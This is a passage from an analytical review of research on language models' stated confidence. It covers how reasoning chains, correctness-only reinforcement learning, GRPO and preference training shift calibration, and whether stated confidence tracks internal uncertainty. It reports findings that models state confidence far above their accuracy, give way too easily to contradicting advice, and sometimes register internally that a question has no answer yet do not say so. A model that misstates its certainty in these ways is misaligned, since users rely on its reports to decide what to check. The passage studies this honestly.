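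Yoon and colleagues attribute the higher AUROC to this use of only two levels. That can't be the whole explanation, because merging finely graded numbers into two groups normally lowers AUROC by turning ordered pairs into ties. More likely, many of the hedges were a habit of style that lowered average confidence and also added random variation to it.

The experiment is limited by its use of a single model and two sets of factual questions, and by how the reasoning was edited. Side paths contain many hedges ("wait, maybe it was..."), so removing them also removed some of the hedging. The editor kept only what supported the final answer, so chains with a wrong answer lost any passage in which the model had considered the right one. The edit is therefore a good test of how one-sided reasoning affects confidence, but a poor way to tell whether the alternatives or the backtracking had more effect.

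### Warranted doubt and needless doubt

Lowering confidence is an improvement only if confidence was too high before, or if it drops more for wrong answers than for right ones. In the removal experiment, the side paths brought confidence closer to accuracy and made it better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, so the doubt they produced was warranted overall.

Longer reasoning also seems to have given warranted doubt to two of the models that Zhao and colleagues tested. With Grok-3 mini, higher reasoning effort cut wrong answers on SimpleQA by 4.4 percentage points. With R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, extending the average chain from 530 to 1,580 tokens cut wrong answers by more than 12 points. When an error disappeared, the model had usually switched to "I don't know" (93.1% and 88.8% of the time, respectively) rather than to the right answer. Neither model's accuracy showed a consistent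 trend, so the extra caution doesn't seem to have lost them many right answers. By contrast, gpt-oss-20b became bolder when told to think longer.

Needless doubt is harder to identify, because a model that rechecks a correct answer doesn't know that it is correct. One sign would be confidence that falls after a check has found nothing wrong. Suppose a check catches a wrong answer with probability $d$ and mistakenly flags a right one with probability $f$. If the answer passes,

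$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1-f}{1-d},$$

which is a rise for any check that catches errors more often than it raises false alarms. With odds of 9 to 1, $d = 0.3$ and $f = 0$, a passed check should raise confidence from 90% to about 93%. If a model goes from "90%" to "80%" after confirming its own calculation, something has gone wrong.

The closest evidence comes from Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt*, though the paper does not cover confidence. They used another language model to judge whether R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning chains were longer than necessary and kept rechecking results that were already correct, and they call this rechecking self-doubt. The judge model labeled 62% of the chains on MATH-500, a set of hard mathematics problems, as showing self-doubt, but only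 5.9% on the much easier GSM8K.

They then asked the model to check first whether the question contained all the necessary information and, if so, to answer in as few tokens as possible. On MATH-500, self-doubt fell to 38.2% and the average response shrank from 3,058 to 2,141 tokens, while accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.6%, so some of the rechecking was probably redundant. On GSM8K, however, the same prompt raised self-doubt to 17.2%. On GSM8K-Zero, whose questions need almost no calculation, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 89.6% although self-doubt fell by only about three points, so most of that gain must have come from something else.

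A model could recheck a correct answer five times and end up more sure of it, less sure or equally sure. Peng and colleagues measured length and accuracy, so their results can't distinguish these outcomes. Reasoning models plausibly waste tokens on rechecking, but the idea that rechecking makes their stated confidence too low is still mostly conjecture. It also fits poorly with the removal experiment, in which R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stayed overconfident on NonambigQA even when all its expressions of doubt were left in.

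### Defending an answer and giving way to criticism

The same model can hold to an answer too firmly and also give one up too easily, depending on where the text in its prompt comes from. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, with an experiment that would be impossible with people. They asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a certain city and recorded its confidence. They then asked again, either displaying the model's first answer or replacing it with "xx". When the answer was replaced, the model had no access to its earlier choice.

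The second prompt also included made-up advice, presented as coming from another language model with a stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or gave no opinion. The main results are for Google's Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

When the model could see its first answer and got no advice, it never changed its answer. When advice contradicted its first answer, it switched 39.2% of the time if it could see that answer and 85.0% of the time if it couldn't. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information.

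The researchers compared these changes with what an ideal observer would do. If the model has confidence $p$ in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ disagrees, Bayes' rule gives

$$\text{new odds} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

The table shows how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below this ideal, on average.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
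|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreed | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagreed | −0.30 | +0.09 |

With the answer hidden, the model reacted to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, but to agreement only 1.10 times as strongly. For example, if a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at 37%, and it would switch answers. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance and should change nothing, made the model switch more often than not if its initial confidence was below 77%.

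When the first answer was visible, the model still gave disagreement about twice its proper weight, after the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing the answer. The boost and the overweighting were both large errors, but they pushed confidence in opposite directions and partly canceled out, leaving a final overconfidence of only 0.09.

Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the model's stubbornness, including that it was just copying the displayed answer. In an easy task of finding an even number, the model rejected the displayed answer 8.8% of the time when it was the model's real answer, and 74.5% of the time when the researchers had secretly replaced it with the wrong one. The effect vanished when they told the model that the displayed answer came from a different language model, and it changed its mind about equally often with the answer visible (33.2%) and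 hidden (31.3%). The displayed words were comparable under both attributions, so the effect depended on whether the model took the answer to be its own.

They found no sign that Gemma gave agreeing advice too much weight when its answer was hidden, which they take as evidence against confirmation bias in this setting. When the answer was visible, confidence was already too close to its maximum to tell. This conflicts less than it may seem to with the findings on chains of thought, because Gemma was given its evidence and only had to weigh it, whereas a model writing a chain of thought also decides which evidence to produce. Such a model could weigh evidence fairly and still go wrong because it had looked for only one kind.

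Applying these results to reasoning takes some extrapolation, because the models answered with a single option and wrote no reasoning, and the researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them, but o1-preview was tested on only 150 questions per condition and its probabilities were not available.

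Still, a model that writes a long chain of thought always has its earlier conclusions in its context, which is the condition that made Gemma more likely to keep its first answer. This experiment wasn't designed to test how a model treats objections it wrote itself. It might give them too much weight, as it does outside criticism, or discount them because it also wrote the first answer.

### One argument five times, three alternatives once

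A small calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how text in a chain of thought could move stated confidence in either direction. Suppose a model starts undecided between an answer and its negation, at odds of 1. It then finds one argument that makes the answer 1.5 times as likely as before, relative to its negation. The odds are now 1.5, a confidence of 60%. If it restates the argument four more times in different words and treats each version as fresh evidence, the odds become

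$$1.5 \times 1.5^4 \approx 7.6,$$

or 88%. The model has learned nothing since it was at 60%.

Now suppose a model starts at odds of 9, or 90%, because it has thought of only one answer. It considers three alternatives and rejects each, but not conclusively, so that each multiplies the odds by 0.7:

$$9 \times 0.7^3 \approx 3.1,$$

or 76%. This drop is justified only if the original 90% had left the alternatives out of account. If it had already allowed for them, rejecting them should have raised confidence.

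Both effects can occur in one chain of thought. A model that began at 60%, repeated its argument four times and partly rejected three alternatives would end at odds of about 2.6 to 1, or 72%. That figure looks reasonable and would not raise the model's ECE if such answers were right 72% of the time, but it depends on how much of each kind of text the model happened to write. This may be why experiments that vary only the length of thought disagree so much.

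The two mechanisms should affect discrimination differently. Repetition multiplies the odds by the same factor whether the answer is right or wrong. This raises confidence in every answer without changing how the answers rank, except where confidence reaches the top of the scale. So AUROC should stay about the same while overconfidence grows.

The effect of considering alternatives on confidence should depend on how well they hold up when examined. If the current answer is right, the alternatives will tend to fail clearly, and each might multiply the odds that the current answer is right by 0.9. If it is wrong, one of the alternatives may be the right answer, and the average factor might be 0.5. Three alternatives would then lower confidence in a right answer from 90% to 87% and in a wrong one from 90% to 53%. AUROC should therefore rise, as it did along the chains of reasoning models. Removing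 the alternatives should lower it, as it did when Yoon and colleagues removed the side paths.

None of these studies included the matching edit for repetition, which would be to delete all but one statement of each supporting argument and ask the model for its percentage again. If models count repeated arguments as fresh evidence, that edit should lower stated confidence by similar factors on right and wrong answers. Deleting the rejected alternatives from the same chains should raise stated confidence, most of all where the answer is wrong.

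## What reinforcement learning for correct answers does to confidence

A chain of thought can raise or lower a model's stated confidence, but the training that taught the model to write it may also have changed how the model reports confidence. Several research groups argue that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers makes models overconfident. The best evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after this training. In these comparisons, the trained models are still overconfident, but the results are mixed on whether the training made their reports worse.

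### What the reward leaves out

Training that rewards only correct answers gives "I don't know" the same reward as an error, so an unsure model does best to guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that refusing is never the best policy if every refusal scores 0 and some answer might score 1. Of the popular leaderboard tests it checked, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench among those that give none. Leaderboards don't update a model's weights, but developers who use the scores to choose between versions will tend to keep the one that guesses.

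This argument is about whether a model answers, and a model that always answers could still write "1% sure" next to its guesses without losing any reward. To see what the reward does to that number, let $h$ be everything the model has written up to and including its answer, let $R(h)$ be the reward, and let $\pi(q \mid h)$ be the probability that the model then states confidence $q$. The average update that comes from the tokens of the number is

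$$\sum_q \pi(q \mid h)\,R(h)\,\nabla \log \pi(q \mid h) = R(h)\,\nabla \sum_q \pi(q \mid h) = 0,$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The pushes towards "55%" and "99%" cancel out. Stated confidence can still change during training, since the same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the number, and updates to the first two also affect the third. But that is a side effect, and nothing in the reward determines its direction.

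We should therefore expect the training to reduce refusals, while its effect on stated percentages could vary from one experiment to the next.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, for example because nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise or it leaves out necessary information. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at declining by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects it targets. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution, but their answers often don't state this. Both findings are what one would expect if training didn't reward models for declining to answer.

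However, models can be fine-tuned for reasoning by imitating long chains of thought as well as by reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues found that models trained only by imitation already refused to answer very rarely. These models might have learned to guess from the chains they copied, which came from a model rewarded for correct answers, or they might never have learned to refuse.

### Lower calibration error, less information

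Damani and colleagues used correctness-only rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B, a base model previously trained only to predict text, once on HotpotQA and once on mathematics problems. They tested each resulting model on the kind of task it was trained on and on several others. After training on HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on that task but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six others. After training on mathematics, it fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics but rose from 0.45 to 0.49 on other tasks.

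The falls came from higher accuracy, which rose from 39.7% to 63.0% on HotpotQA. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 93% before training and 100% after. On the six other tasks, confidence rose by about the same amount but accuracy hardly changed, so the ECE went up. After training, the AUROC was 0.50 on HotpotQA and on the other tasks, so the model's stated confidence was no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. It had been little help before training, when the AUROC was 0.54.

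The comparison is also flawed because the researchers asked the two models for confidence in different ways. They prompted the base model to analyze its confidence and then report it. The trained model had never had to state a confidence during training. To its finished output, they appended a sentence saying that thinking time had ended and that its confidence was equal to a number, which the model filled in. In a separate test, they had the HotpotQA-trained model analyze its uncertainty first, and its ECE on the other tasks was 0.39, about the same as the base model's 0.40. The apparent harm to calibration on unfamiliar tasks may therefore come largely from the way they asked. The analysis made less difference on HotpotQA, where it lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

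Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, ran a similar experiment, using GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with its thinking mode off. They report that the model's average confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98, while the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to 0.001. These figures probably refer to confidence calculated from token probabilities rather than stated confidence. With them, they report a measure of overconfidence that rose from 0.312 to 0.362, and their table of results gives exactly those values for confidence calculated from token probabilities. For stated confidence, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

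The measure is also doubtful. The paper's formula defines it as the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins, so it can't be larger than the ECE, yet the value reported after training is 0.362 for a model whose ECE was 0.248.

Their table has clearer evidence about stated confidence. Averaged over five mathematics tests, accuracy rose from 46.4% to 57.4% and the ECE fell from 0.435 to 0.372, but the AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532. The AUROC fell on all five tests. Four of these are small, with about 30 to 50 problems, but on the 500 problems of MATH-500 it fell from 0.566 to 0.475, slightly worse than chance. The AUROC of confidence based on token probabilities fell much less, from 0.796 to 0.749. The trained model's probabilities still ranked its answers fairly well, but its written percentages had become nearly useless for ranking them.

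An example with invented numbers shows how the calibration error can fall while this happens. A model answers 100 questions before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 65 |
| Stated confidence | 95% on 60 answers (35 right), 80% on 40 answers (15 right) | 97% on every answer |
| ECE | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Accuracy rose by 15 points and average confidence by 8, so the ECE fell by 0.07 regardless of how confidence was distributed over the answers.

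The distribution of stated confidence matters to someone who relies on the numbers. Before training, a regular user could learn from experience that answers marked "95%" were right about 58% of the time and those marked "80%" about 38%, and check the second group more carefully. After training, the user can learn only that answers marked "97%" are right 65% of the time. The user can still correct for the inflated confidence, but can no longer use it to tell which answers need more checking.

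### The opposite result from the same model

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a correctness-only reward on mathematics problems from the same collection, mainly as a baseline for their own method. Stated confidence became much more informative, although they describe models trained this way as "systematically overconfident". Averaged over three training runs, the AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.644 to 0.775, and the ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.199. Results moved in the same direction in programming, and in smaller models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, where the AUROC on mathematics rose by 0.09 and 0.17.

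The table compares stated confidence before and after correctness-only training in the three studies.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues | HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 56% → 73% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
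| Damani and colleagues | Mathematics | Five other sets | 48% → 53% | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 46% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.61 → 0.53 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | Mathematics | 44% → 71% | 0.47 → 0.20 | 0.64 → 0.78 |
| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics | Programming | 46% → 50% | 0.42 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| Fan and colleagues | Programming | Programming | 46% → 58% | 0.42 → 0.18 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
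| Fan and colleagues | Programming | Mathematics | 44% → 56% | 0.47 → 0.34 | 0.64 → 0.73 |

We can again estimate average confidence by adding accuracy and ECE. In Fan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, it was about 91% both before and after training, and in their programming experiment it fell from 87% to 76%. Calibration also improved when they tested the mathematics model on programming and the programming model on mathematics, whereas Damani and colleagues' models became less well calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

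The two studies of Qwen3-8B differ in at least two ways that could matter. Fan and colleagues had the model answer, then point out specific steps that might be wrong, and then state its confidence, while Ma and colleagues asked for its confidence right after the answer. Fan and colleagues also allowed up to 8,192 tokens per response during training, compared with 3,000 for Ma and colleagues.

The request for an analysis can't explain the whole improvement, because the model got the same request before training. But training might have made the model better at the analysis, since a model that has learned to solve more problems may also find more of its own mistakes when it has to look for them.

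Chance could also explain part of the disagreement. The AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.06 across Fan and colleagues' three mathematics runs, so a single run could easily fall well above or below the average. In programming, the increase was no larger than one standard deviation. Ma and colleagues' figures appear to come from a single run. Still, a drop of 0.08 in one study and an average rise of 0.13 in the other are hard to explain by chance alone.

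Part of the rise in AUROC could come from a change in which questions the model gets wrong. If training lets a model solve all the moderately hard problems and leaves only the hardest ones wrong, right and wrong answers become easier to tell apart. A model that always gives lower confidence on harder problems will then get a higher AUROC, even if its stated confidence carries no new information. But this could just as well have happened in the other study, where accuracy also rose.

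In Fan and colleagues' results, the model's confidence numbers already clustered on a few values before this training. On programming questions, the model used 16 different values before training and 17 after. These results rule out the common complaint that the training causes the clustering.

### Does the best policy have to be certain?

According to Ma and colleagues, the results in their experiment had to happen, because overconfidence is "a structural consequence of trajectory-level RLVR". (A trajectory is a complete response, including the reasoning.) They support this with a mathematical claim, Proposition 4.1. For a question $x$, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes response $y$, and let $\mathcal{Y}^+$ be the set of all responses with a correct answer. Training tries to maximize the chance of a correct response,

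$$J = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}^+} \pi(y \mid x).$$

The proposition states that, unless something in the training rewards variety, any policy that maximizes $J$ gives probability 1 to a single response.

As a counterexample, suppose two responses are correct and the model writes each of them half the time. Then $J = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, the maximum. The proof in the main text relies on a theorem about linear optimization, which guarantees that at least one of the best solutions, but not necessarily all of them, lies at a corner of the set of possibilities, where one response has all the probability. According to the longer proof in the appendix, any distribution over correct responses does equally well. The argument therefore shows only that a collapsed policy is among the best ones.

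A better argument for collapse looks at the path that training takes. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and the probabilities follow from the scores in the usual way (a softmax). Exact gradient ascent on $J$ then changes the ratio between two correct responses at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = (\pi_1 - \pi_2)(1 - J).$$

As long as the model makes mistakes ($J < 1$), the more common correct response pulls further ahead of the other, so the model's responses tend to become less varied. This effect weakens as the mistakes disappear, and a network where all responses share the same weights may behave differently.

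Even complete collapse would not prove that the model is overconfident, because at the maximum every response is correct and complete certainty is justified. Ma and colleagues recognize that overconfidence must arise on new questions. They argue that a model nearly certain on its training questions will also be nearly certain on similar ones, even though a small change in the question can change whether its answer is correct. This argument is plausible, but it doesn't require the proposition, and they don't show how far the certainty extends beyond the training questions.

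The argument also concerns the probability of a response, not the confidence written in it. A model could put all its probability on a correct solution that ends with "I'm 55% sure" and get the full reward every time. So the proposition, even if repaired, would at most explain why token probabilities rise and responses become more alike, not why Ma and colleagues' model started writing higher percentages.

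### Dividing by the spread of the rewards

A more specific explanation is that the last step of GRPO's formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that this division can make a model extremely overconfident when its task is to predict the probability of a chance event.

In the first experiment, a table of probabilities stood in for the language model. Each question belonged to one of 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" outcomes, and the model had to predict the probability of "yes" as a number between 0.01 and 0.99. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the actual outcome. This is a proper scoring rule, so the best prediction was the true rate. With GRPO, the model instead learned to predict 0.99 for every category with a rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category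 with a rate below it. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards.

They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a given gene would strongly affect cells, using results from laboratory experiments. The ECE was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 with a corrected version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Two other algorithms that don't divide by it did about as well as the corrected version. The AUROC was slightly lower with the division (0.69 against 0.72), and accuracy was about the same throughout.

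A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose an event has a true rate of 80%, and half of a group's predictions are 0.8 and half are 0.9. When the event occurs, 0.9 gets the better score, but only by $\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.8 = 0.12$. When it doesn't occur, 0.9 gets the worse score by $\ln 0.2 - \ln 0.1 = 0.69$. The average advantage of predicting 0.9, measured from the group mean, is then

$$0.8 \times \frac{0.12}{2} - 0.2 \times \frac{0.69}{2} \approx -0.02,$$

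so training correctly favors 0.8. Dividing by the standard deviation turns every advantage in this example into +1 or −1, however large the original difference was. The average for 0.9 becomes $0.8 - 0.2 = +0.6$. The rare but severe penalty for overconfidence now counts no more than the frequent small gain, and training favors the bolder prediction. Once most predictions are at 0.9, the same thing happens between 0.9 and 0.95.

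The explanation is convincing for this task, but it doesn't carry over to correctness-only training. Bereket and Leskovec based the reward on the predicted number itself. When the reward depends only on correctness, all right answers to a question get one value and all wrong answers another. Dividing both values by the same positive number changes how strongly that question affects training but not which answers it favors, and the stated confidence still doesn't affect the reward. Damani and colleagues also removed the division from their version of GRPO, and their model still came to state a confidence close to 100% after every answer.

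The finding matters more for attempts to fix a model's stated confidence by rewarding accurate confidence. Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward but keeping the division may remove the incentive to report confidence honestly, which is the reason to use such a rule.

### An answer token that repeats the conclusion

In an Amazon study, *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues looked for the cause of overconfidence in the chain of thought. They measured the probability of the token that gives the model's decision, such as "B" in a multiple-choice test or "Unsafe" in content moderation. They used three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

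GRPO made the models more accurate and lowered their ECE somewhat. For the largest model on CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.8% and ECE fell from 16.8 to 14.8 points. Since ECE fell by less than accuracy rose, average confidence must have increased by about one point, from an already high 97%. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in ECE to accuracy, because the distribution of confidence looked almost the same before and after training.

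They next sampled 64 responses per question from the models as they were before this training. Between 94.6% and 99.9% of the responses gave the decision token a probability above 0.99. They conclude that reinforcement learning can't improve calibration because there are no well-calibrated responses for it to reinforce. That is true, but such responses wouldn't help even if they existed, because training only for correctness gives a right answer the same reward whether its probability is 0.7 or 0.99.

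To find out where the certainty came from, they replaced the reasoning behind an answer with reasoning from a different question that led to a different option. The models switched to the new option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The decision token evidently copies the conclusion of the text before it. Damani and colleagues had suspected this, and Welch and colleagues found it in models that answer questions about images.

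This is good evidence that the decision token's probability is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning is sound. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training, because the extreme probabilities appeared before the researchers began their own GRPO training, although Qwen3 had already been trained for long reasoning.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns directly from labeled answers, has a different weakness. After supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model's ECE on CommonsenseQA was only 6.0 points. But that model answered without a chain of thought, so there was no earlier conclusion for the decision token to copy. Either the missing chain of thought or the training method could explain the better calibration.

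Yaldiz and colleagues never asked for a written percentage, so their experiment doesn't show what happened to stated confidence. A model might copy "B" with near certainty and then give its confidence as 60% when asked.

### Training on human preferences

An older kind of reinforcement learning uses a reward model trained on people's choices between responses, and its reward can depend directly on how sure a response sounds. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took a standard collection of better and worse replies and made two copies of each, adding a random confidence score between 7 and 10 to one copy and between 0 and 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher rating to the copy with the high confidence score, whether the reply was one of the better or worse ones. When the better reply had the low score and the worse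 reply had the high one, the reward models rated the worse reply higher much more often than they did without any scores.

In that case the updates to stated confidence no longer cancel out. The reward becomes $R(h, q)$, which increases with $q$, so training pushes stated confidence up whether or not the answer is right.

Models stated higher confidence after preference training. On CommonsenseQA, their confidence scores were concentrated at the top of a scale from 0 to 10, while their earlier versions used more of the scale. When Leng and colleagues trained models themselves with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, accuracy generally improved, but ECE rose and AUROC fell.

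The bias they measured doesn't fully explain this result. The prompts in their ordinary PPO training didn't include a request for a confidence score, so the reward models had few if any scores to favor. The reward models may have favored confident wording in general, which could then have raised the confidence scores the model stated, but the experiment with added scores didn't test wording.

Their attempt to remove the bias suggests that it does matter. They fine-tuned the reward model to give higher rewards to high confidence scores on better replies and to low ones on worse replies. Using it in PPO training lowered the ECE of Llama3-8B on GSM8K by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO, and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Some of the new training prompts also asked for a score, which could have improved calibration by itself. But calibration was worse in a control with the same prompts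 and the uncorrected reward model, so the correction must have made a difference.

This is a known way that preference training, but not correctness-only training, can make a model overconfident. Many released models have had both kinds of training, so when one is overconfident, its answers alone aren't enough to determine which kind caused it.

### How far "systematic" is justified

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better than ordinary ones at stating their confidence in nearly all their comparisons. Zeng and colleagues found that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning were usually the best calibrated on mathematics, science and logic. Both studies compared different models, so other differences in training could be responsible. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with correctness-only training doing large and general harm to stated confidence.

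"Systematically overconfident" fairly describes a model after this training. In all nine rows of the table above, the trained model still had an ECE of at least 0.18, and its stated confidence was far above its accuracy. The reward gives us no reason to expect better calibration. These were small open models, with seven or eight billion parameters, so the description may not fit the largest ones.

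The word is too strong as a claim about what the training changes. The ECE fell on every task that resembled the training, mostly because accuracy rose. On other tasks, it rose in one study, where the way the model was asked probably contributed, and fell in another. The AUROC dropped in two studies and rose in the third. These results are consistent with a side effect that has no fixed direction.

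Response length might explain some of the disagreement. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' correctness-only model wrote only 92 tokens on average, which leaves little room to try alternatives or recheck a step. Ma and colleagues used a mode without extended thinking and capped responses at 3,000 tokens in training. Fan and colleagues allowed more than twice as many tokens and also had the model look for weak steps, and theirs is the study in which stated confidence became more informative. The reasoning models that did well in Yoon and colleagues' comparisons wrote long chains with alternatives and backtracking, and lost much of their advantage when the researchers removed those parts.

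Training only for correctness may thus improve a model's stated confidence when it leads the model to write reasoning that exposes doubt, but may have no effect or do some harm when it only makes short answers more accurate. This is a conjecture based on three studies that also differ in their models, prompts and tasks. If it is right, training the same model with the same reward but different length limits, and asking for confidence the same way each time, would raise the AUROC only in the runs where the model learned to consider and reject other answers.

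## Whether stated confidence reports what the model internally registers

After training that rewards only correctness, a model's token probabilities can still separate right answers from wrong ones even when its written percentages hardly do. This raises the question of honesty in the second sense, whether the model's stated confidence matches its own uncertainty, even if that uncertainty is poorly founded.

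By the usual measures, a model's stated confidence often doesn't match its internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) scored models on the averaged faithfulness measure, where a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. Every model scored about 0.5 or less when it wasn't asked to express uncertainty. Asking for uncertainty raised scores by up to 0.2, but the certainty of the wording still correlated only weakly with internal confidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities for the same answers and found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher on average. In the worst cases, the model spread its probability over several tokens and was usually wrong, but still reported high confidence.

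Both comparisons require knowing which internal quantity the model's stated confidence should match. Researchers have used agreement among repeated samples, token probabilities, patterns in the activations and the model's later behavior for this. Stated confidence can match one of these but not another.

### Answering first and committing later

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with behavior. The design comes from experiments in which a rat picks a side based on a smell, then either waits for a reward or gives up and starts again.

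The model first answers a question, with no hint that it may later withdraw the answer. In a separate request, it is given the question and its answer again and rates how likely the answer is to be right, usually on ten levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third request, it decides whether to show the answer to a fictitious user or to abstain, which counts as "I don't know". The standard prompt for this step includes a warning that some questions have no correct option and that it is better to be safe. Reasoning models are also given their original chain of thought in the second and third requests.

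Kumaran then asked which of two things stated confidence predicts better, the decision or the correctness of the answer:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The study tested 46 combinations of eight models, four sets of questions, two wordings of the last prompt and two formats for confidence. The average $\Delta$ was 0.16, so stated confidence predicted what the model would do much better than it predicted whether the model was right. For answer-token probability, available in 23 combinations, the average $\Delta$ was indistinguishable from zero. The 46 combinations share models and questions, so they are weaker evidence than 46 separate experiments, but the result also held without the warning in the prompt.

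For the four reasoning models, $\Delta$ was positive in 15 of 16 cells, with a median of 0.16. The median for ordinary models under the same conditions was 0.13, and the difference was not significant. The study therefore gives no evidence that deliberation changes how closely stated confidence follows the truth relative to the decision. This is a weak test because only one model, Qwen3-235B, appeared both with and without its thinking mode.

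Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is mainly a readout of how ready the model is to stand behind its answer.

### A poor estimate with a threshold

A positive $\Delta$ could also arise more simply, if stated confidence is just a poor estimate of correctness and the model abstains whenever that estimate falls below some threshold. Suppose the model rates 50 answers at 90% and gets 30 of them right, rates another 50 at 30% and gets 20 right, and abstains on all of the second group. Its confidence predicts the decision to abstain perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.60, so $\Delta$ is 0.40.

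Kumaran recognizes this and sets out two accounts of the stated confidence $c$. In the first, it is a signal of truth plus noise. In the second, it is a signal of truth plus a separate readiness to commit, which is unrelated to correctness:

$$c = z_{\text{truth}} + \text{noise} \qquad \text{or} \qquad c = z_{\text{truth}} + z_{\text{commit}}$$

In both, the model abstains when $c$ is too low. To tell them apart, Kumaran used answer-token probability as a proxy for the signal of truth, subtracted from stated confidence the part that a linear fit on this probability could predict, and tested what the remainder predicted. He also ran the test with the two measures swapped. The table gives the median AUROC over eight cells from ordinary models.

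| What remains of | Predicting the decision | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the part shared with token probability | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, without the part shared with stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The remainder of stated confidence still predicted the decision but did not consistently predict correctness. Its AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.40 to 0.58 across individual cells, so in some of them a higher remainder went with more errors. Kumaran takes this as support for the second account, because pure noise should predict neither the decision nor correctness.

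That last step doesn't follow if the model applies a threshold to $c$. Suppose the signal of truth is 65%, noise lowers the stated figure to 55%, and the threshold is 60%. The model abstains because of the noise, so the noise predicts the decision. If the noise is unrelated to correctness, the two equations differ only in the name of the second term.

The analysis excludes noise that varies from one request to the next. The model reported its confidence and made its decision in separate requests, so whatever remained must have been stable enough to affect both. It could be a readiness to commit, or a consistent misjudgment in which a wrong answer looks equally plausible to the model when it rates the answer and when it decides whether to show it. Kumaran comes close to allowing for this, noting that a subjective estimate of correctness can be badly calibrated and still count as confidence.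 If the cause is misjudgment, the model would be reporting its assessment faithfully, but the assessment would be wrong.

### Why token probability is a poor reference after reasoning

The analysis also depends on token probability being a good proxy for the evidence behind an answer. It was a reasonably good proxy in the ordinary models, where its AUROC for correctness ranged from 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for stated confidence on the ten-level scale. But in a reasoning model, the answer token mostly copies the conclusion of the chain of thought.

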